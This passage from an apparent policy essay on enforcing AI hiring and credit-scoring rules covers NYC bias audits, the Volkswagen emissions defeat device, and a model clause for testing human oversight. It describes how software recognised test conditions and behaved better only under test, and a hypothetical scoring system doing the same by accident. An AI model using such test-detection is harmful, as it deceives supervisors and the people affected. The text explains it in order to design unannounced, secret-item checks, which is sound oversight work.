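The reports that employers published may also overrepresent favorable results. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a related study said many tools on the market fall below that level. They also said some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Employers had a reason to withhold low ratios, which could help someone sue them for discrimination, while the fine for publishing nothing was at most $1,500 a day per violation.

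Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits, and 53% of these contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier figure, because one audit contains many ratios. They also found a more serious problem with the test data that the rules allow auditors to use when there are too few real applications. One auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores favour no group on average, so the software would probably look fair in such an audit even if it was biased.

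Missing data can change a result just as much. Suppose the software selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the women's ratio is 0.9. Another 50 applicants did not give their sex. If all 50 were women and the software rejected them, it selected 45 of 150 women, or 30%, and the ratio falls to 0.6. Gerchick and colleagues made this assumption for each group in turn and found that 70% of the ratios they could examine might have been below 0.8. When they instead assumed that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the figure was 28%.

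The city's enforcement did not make up for these gaps. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor. The city agency responsible for the law had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. The agency had relied on complaints to discover violations, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency.

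Vague rules may be one reason why one reader found a single problem and another found 17. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the law's rules leave the auditor to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. But the agency had also ignored its own enforcement workbook and had not consulted the city's technology office, and even exact criteria help only if inspectors apply them. The agency has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and software demonstrations where appropriate.

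The simplest way to address the problem of scope would be to require every employer that uses hiring software to file a dated statement that the law applies, or the reasons why it does not. An inspector could then check those reasons, and a missing statement would itself be a violation. The AI Act contains a partial version of this requirement. A provider that considers its system exempt from the high-risk rules, although its use is listed in Annex III, must document that assessment and show it to an authority on request. The authority still has to know that the system exists before it can ask.

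### The emissions test that Volkswagen's cars recognised

Outsiders in New York often had no result to check, but even a result that any laboratory can repeat may be misleading, as happened with Volkswagen's diesel cars. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the cars met the emissions standard in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides in normal driving. Yacobucci (2015), of the Congressional Research Service, reported that Volkswagen had admitted installing the software that caused this difference in nearly half a million cars in the United States.

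Volkswagen's software could detect when a car was undergoing an official emissions test. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the EPA's violation notice, which lists the signals the software used: steering wheel position, speed, how long the engine had been running, and air pressure. These signals followed a known pattern during the official test. The software turned the emissions controls fully on when it detected that pattern and reduced them at other times.

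A second laboratory following the same procedure would have passed the cars too, so repeating the test could not have exposed the deception. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that a different kind of measurement led regulators to the software. In 2014, a team from West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, measured high nitrogen oxide emissions from the cars in use. By then, affected cars had been on sale since the 2009 model year. The Auto Channel's *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement* (2015) reports that the EPA then told manufacturers it was adding evaluations designed to find such software.

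Credit-scoring software could treat test cases differently from real ones without anyone intending to cheat. Suppose every statement in the vendor's test package has a customer number beginning with 999. An engineer adds a rule that sends these statements to a slower, more accurate reading program, because that makes faults easier to investigate, and the rule stays in the released version. The supervisor reruns the package and gets the reported 96%, but real customers' statements go through the faster program, which reads only 88% of salaries correctly.

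The supervisor can detect this by drawing 1,000 statements from the bank's logs and having people read the salaries. With 1,000 statements in each set, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about two and a half percentage points. The supervisor can also send new test statements through the same channel as ordinary applications, with ordinary customer numbers.

Supervisors should keep the test items secret but disclose the rules. A vendor cannot design its system to comply unless it knows beforehand what the supervisor will measure and what counts as a pass, but it does not need to know which statements the supervisor will use or on which day. Volkswagen's engineers could match their software to the emissions test because they could predict its conditions as well as its limits.

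### Objections to requiring stronger evidence

**Small firms.** By the estimates above, the first five forms of evidence cost a vendor about €20,500. A vendor with 40 client banks could cover this by charging each around €500, but a new company with two clients would have to charge each more than €10,000. The Digital Omnibus text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, requires the Commission to create a simplified documentation form for smaller companies. It also allows their quality management to be proportionate to their size, provided they keep the degree of rigour needed for compliance.

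A shorter form reduces the amount a small vendor has to write, but not the testing it has to do. A weaker test for small vendors would be hard to justify, because an applicant wrongly refused by a small vendor's software loses the same loan as one wrongly refused by a large vendor's. Sharing the fixed costs of testing would be better. A supervisor could pay €5,000 once to prepare 1,000 statements with verified salaries and use them to test 20 vendors, or €250 per vendor. The supervisor would have to replace the statements regularly, since some would probably leak.

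Trade secrets are a weak reason to withhold evidence that goes only to an authority. Söderlund explains that EU trade-secrets law allows disclosure to public authorities where other rules require it, and that the AI Act binds everyone who receives such information to confidentiality. For many tests, the supervisor also doesn't need to see the model, because the supervisor can submit statements through a programming interface and count the correct answers.

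Confidentiality does prevent the public from checking the authority. Söderlund recalls that the US Federal Trade Commission investigated whether Google had manipulated search results in its own favour, then closed the case with only a short statement. Similar allegations in Europe led to a fine of €2.42 billion in 2017. A supervisor that clears a scoring system should therefore publish the method, the counts and its reasons, none of which would let a competitor copy the model.

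**Privacy.** Testing for discrimination may require data that a bank would otherwise avoid collecting, such as ethnicity. The New York audits show that a few missing answers about such data can reverse the result. The recitals of the Digital Omnibus describe bias detection as a substantial public interest and extend the legal basis for using sensitive data to organisations that deploy high-risk systems. These organisations may use the data only in exceptional cases, when strictly necessary and with safeguards. A bank could rely on this legal basis for a yearly test on a limited sample, but could hardly use it to justify adding every customer's ethnicity to the ordinary loan file.

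**Fixed thresholds can become outdated.** If the rule requires software to read 95% of salaries correctly and every product soon reaches 99%, the threshold no longer protects anyone. A regulator can give each number an expiry date, so that someone has to reconsider it. It can also choose criteria that stay relevant as the software changes. A requirement that officers catch 70 of 100 errors may become too lenient or too strict, but a requirement that there be fewer errors after review than before still makes sense when the model improves, because it compares the officers with the current model.

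Companies may work to improve a metric and neglect its purpose. The 0.8 ratio is only a rule of thumb in US discrimination law, yet *Null Compliance* argues that employers and developers have strong incentives to aim for it. The published reports don't show how much of the pattern comes from fairer software and how much from selective publication. Companies will find it harder to neglect the purpose of human oversight if the test also counts the correct outputs that officers overturn. A regulator should also keep the general duty in force, so that passing the test is never a complete defence.

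### A model clause for human oversight

The following illustrative clause applies these answers to one duty, human oversight of consumer credit scoring. A legislature, or a supervisor with the power to make detailed rules, could adopt it. Its numbers come from the seeded-error test described earlier.

1. **Goal.** The people who review credit scores must be able to oversee the system effectively. Passing the test below is evidence that they can, but it does not prevent the authority from showing that oversight is ineffective for another reason.
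2. **Scope.** A lender that uses scoring software and believes this clause does not apply to it must send the authority a dated statement of its reasons before using the software.
3. **Test.** Once a year, and before each new version that changes more than 1% of decisions on a sample of stored applications, at least 20 reviewers must together review 2,000 outputs at their normal pace. The outputs must include 100 known errors of several types, each of which a reviewer could detect from the available information.
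4. **Pass condition.** Review must reduce the total number of errors by at least 30%, and reviewers must catch at least half of the errors of each type.
5. **Evidence.** The lender must keep the version identifiers, outputs, reviewers' decisions and scoring code for five years, in a form that lets the authority recalculate the result. It must list every test it started, including those it failed or abandoned.
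6. **Unannounced checks.** The authority may supply its own errors and choose the day of a test.
7. **Failure.** A lender that fails must correct the cause and repeat the test with new errors. Until it passes, it may not use the score to refuse anyone.
8. **Alternatives.** A lender may use a different test if the authority approves it before the lender knows the result. Lenders with too few reviewers or applications may combine their tests.
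9. **Expiry.** The numbers in this clause expire after three years unless the authority renews them.

The goal in the clause's first paragraph is as open-ended as Article 14, so a supervisor could still object to an oversight arrangement that nobody had imagined when the clause was written. The lender still chooses its screens, training and staffing, but it can no longer skip measuring the result, choose which results to keep, or decide what counts as a pass after seeing them.

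The northern branch would fail because its officers increased the number of errors. The southern branch reduced errors by 51%, but its result would depend on which errors its officers caught. Suppose they found 45 of 50 misread salaries, 20 of 25 mixed-up files and 5 of 25 missing warnings. They would meet the overall target but still fail, because they caught only a fifth of the missing warnings. The bank would have to find out whether the vendor had never explained when a warning should appear or the officers had forgotten.
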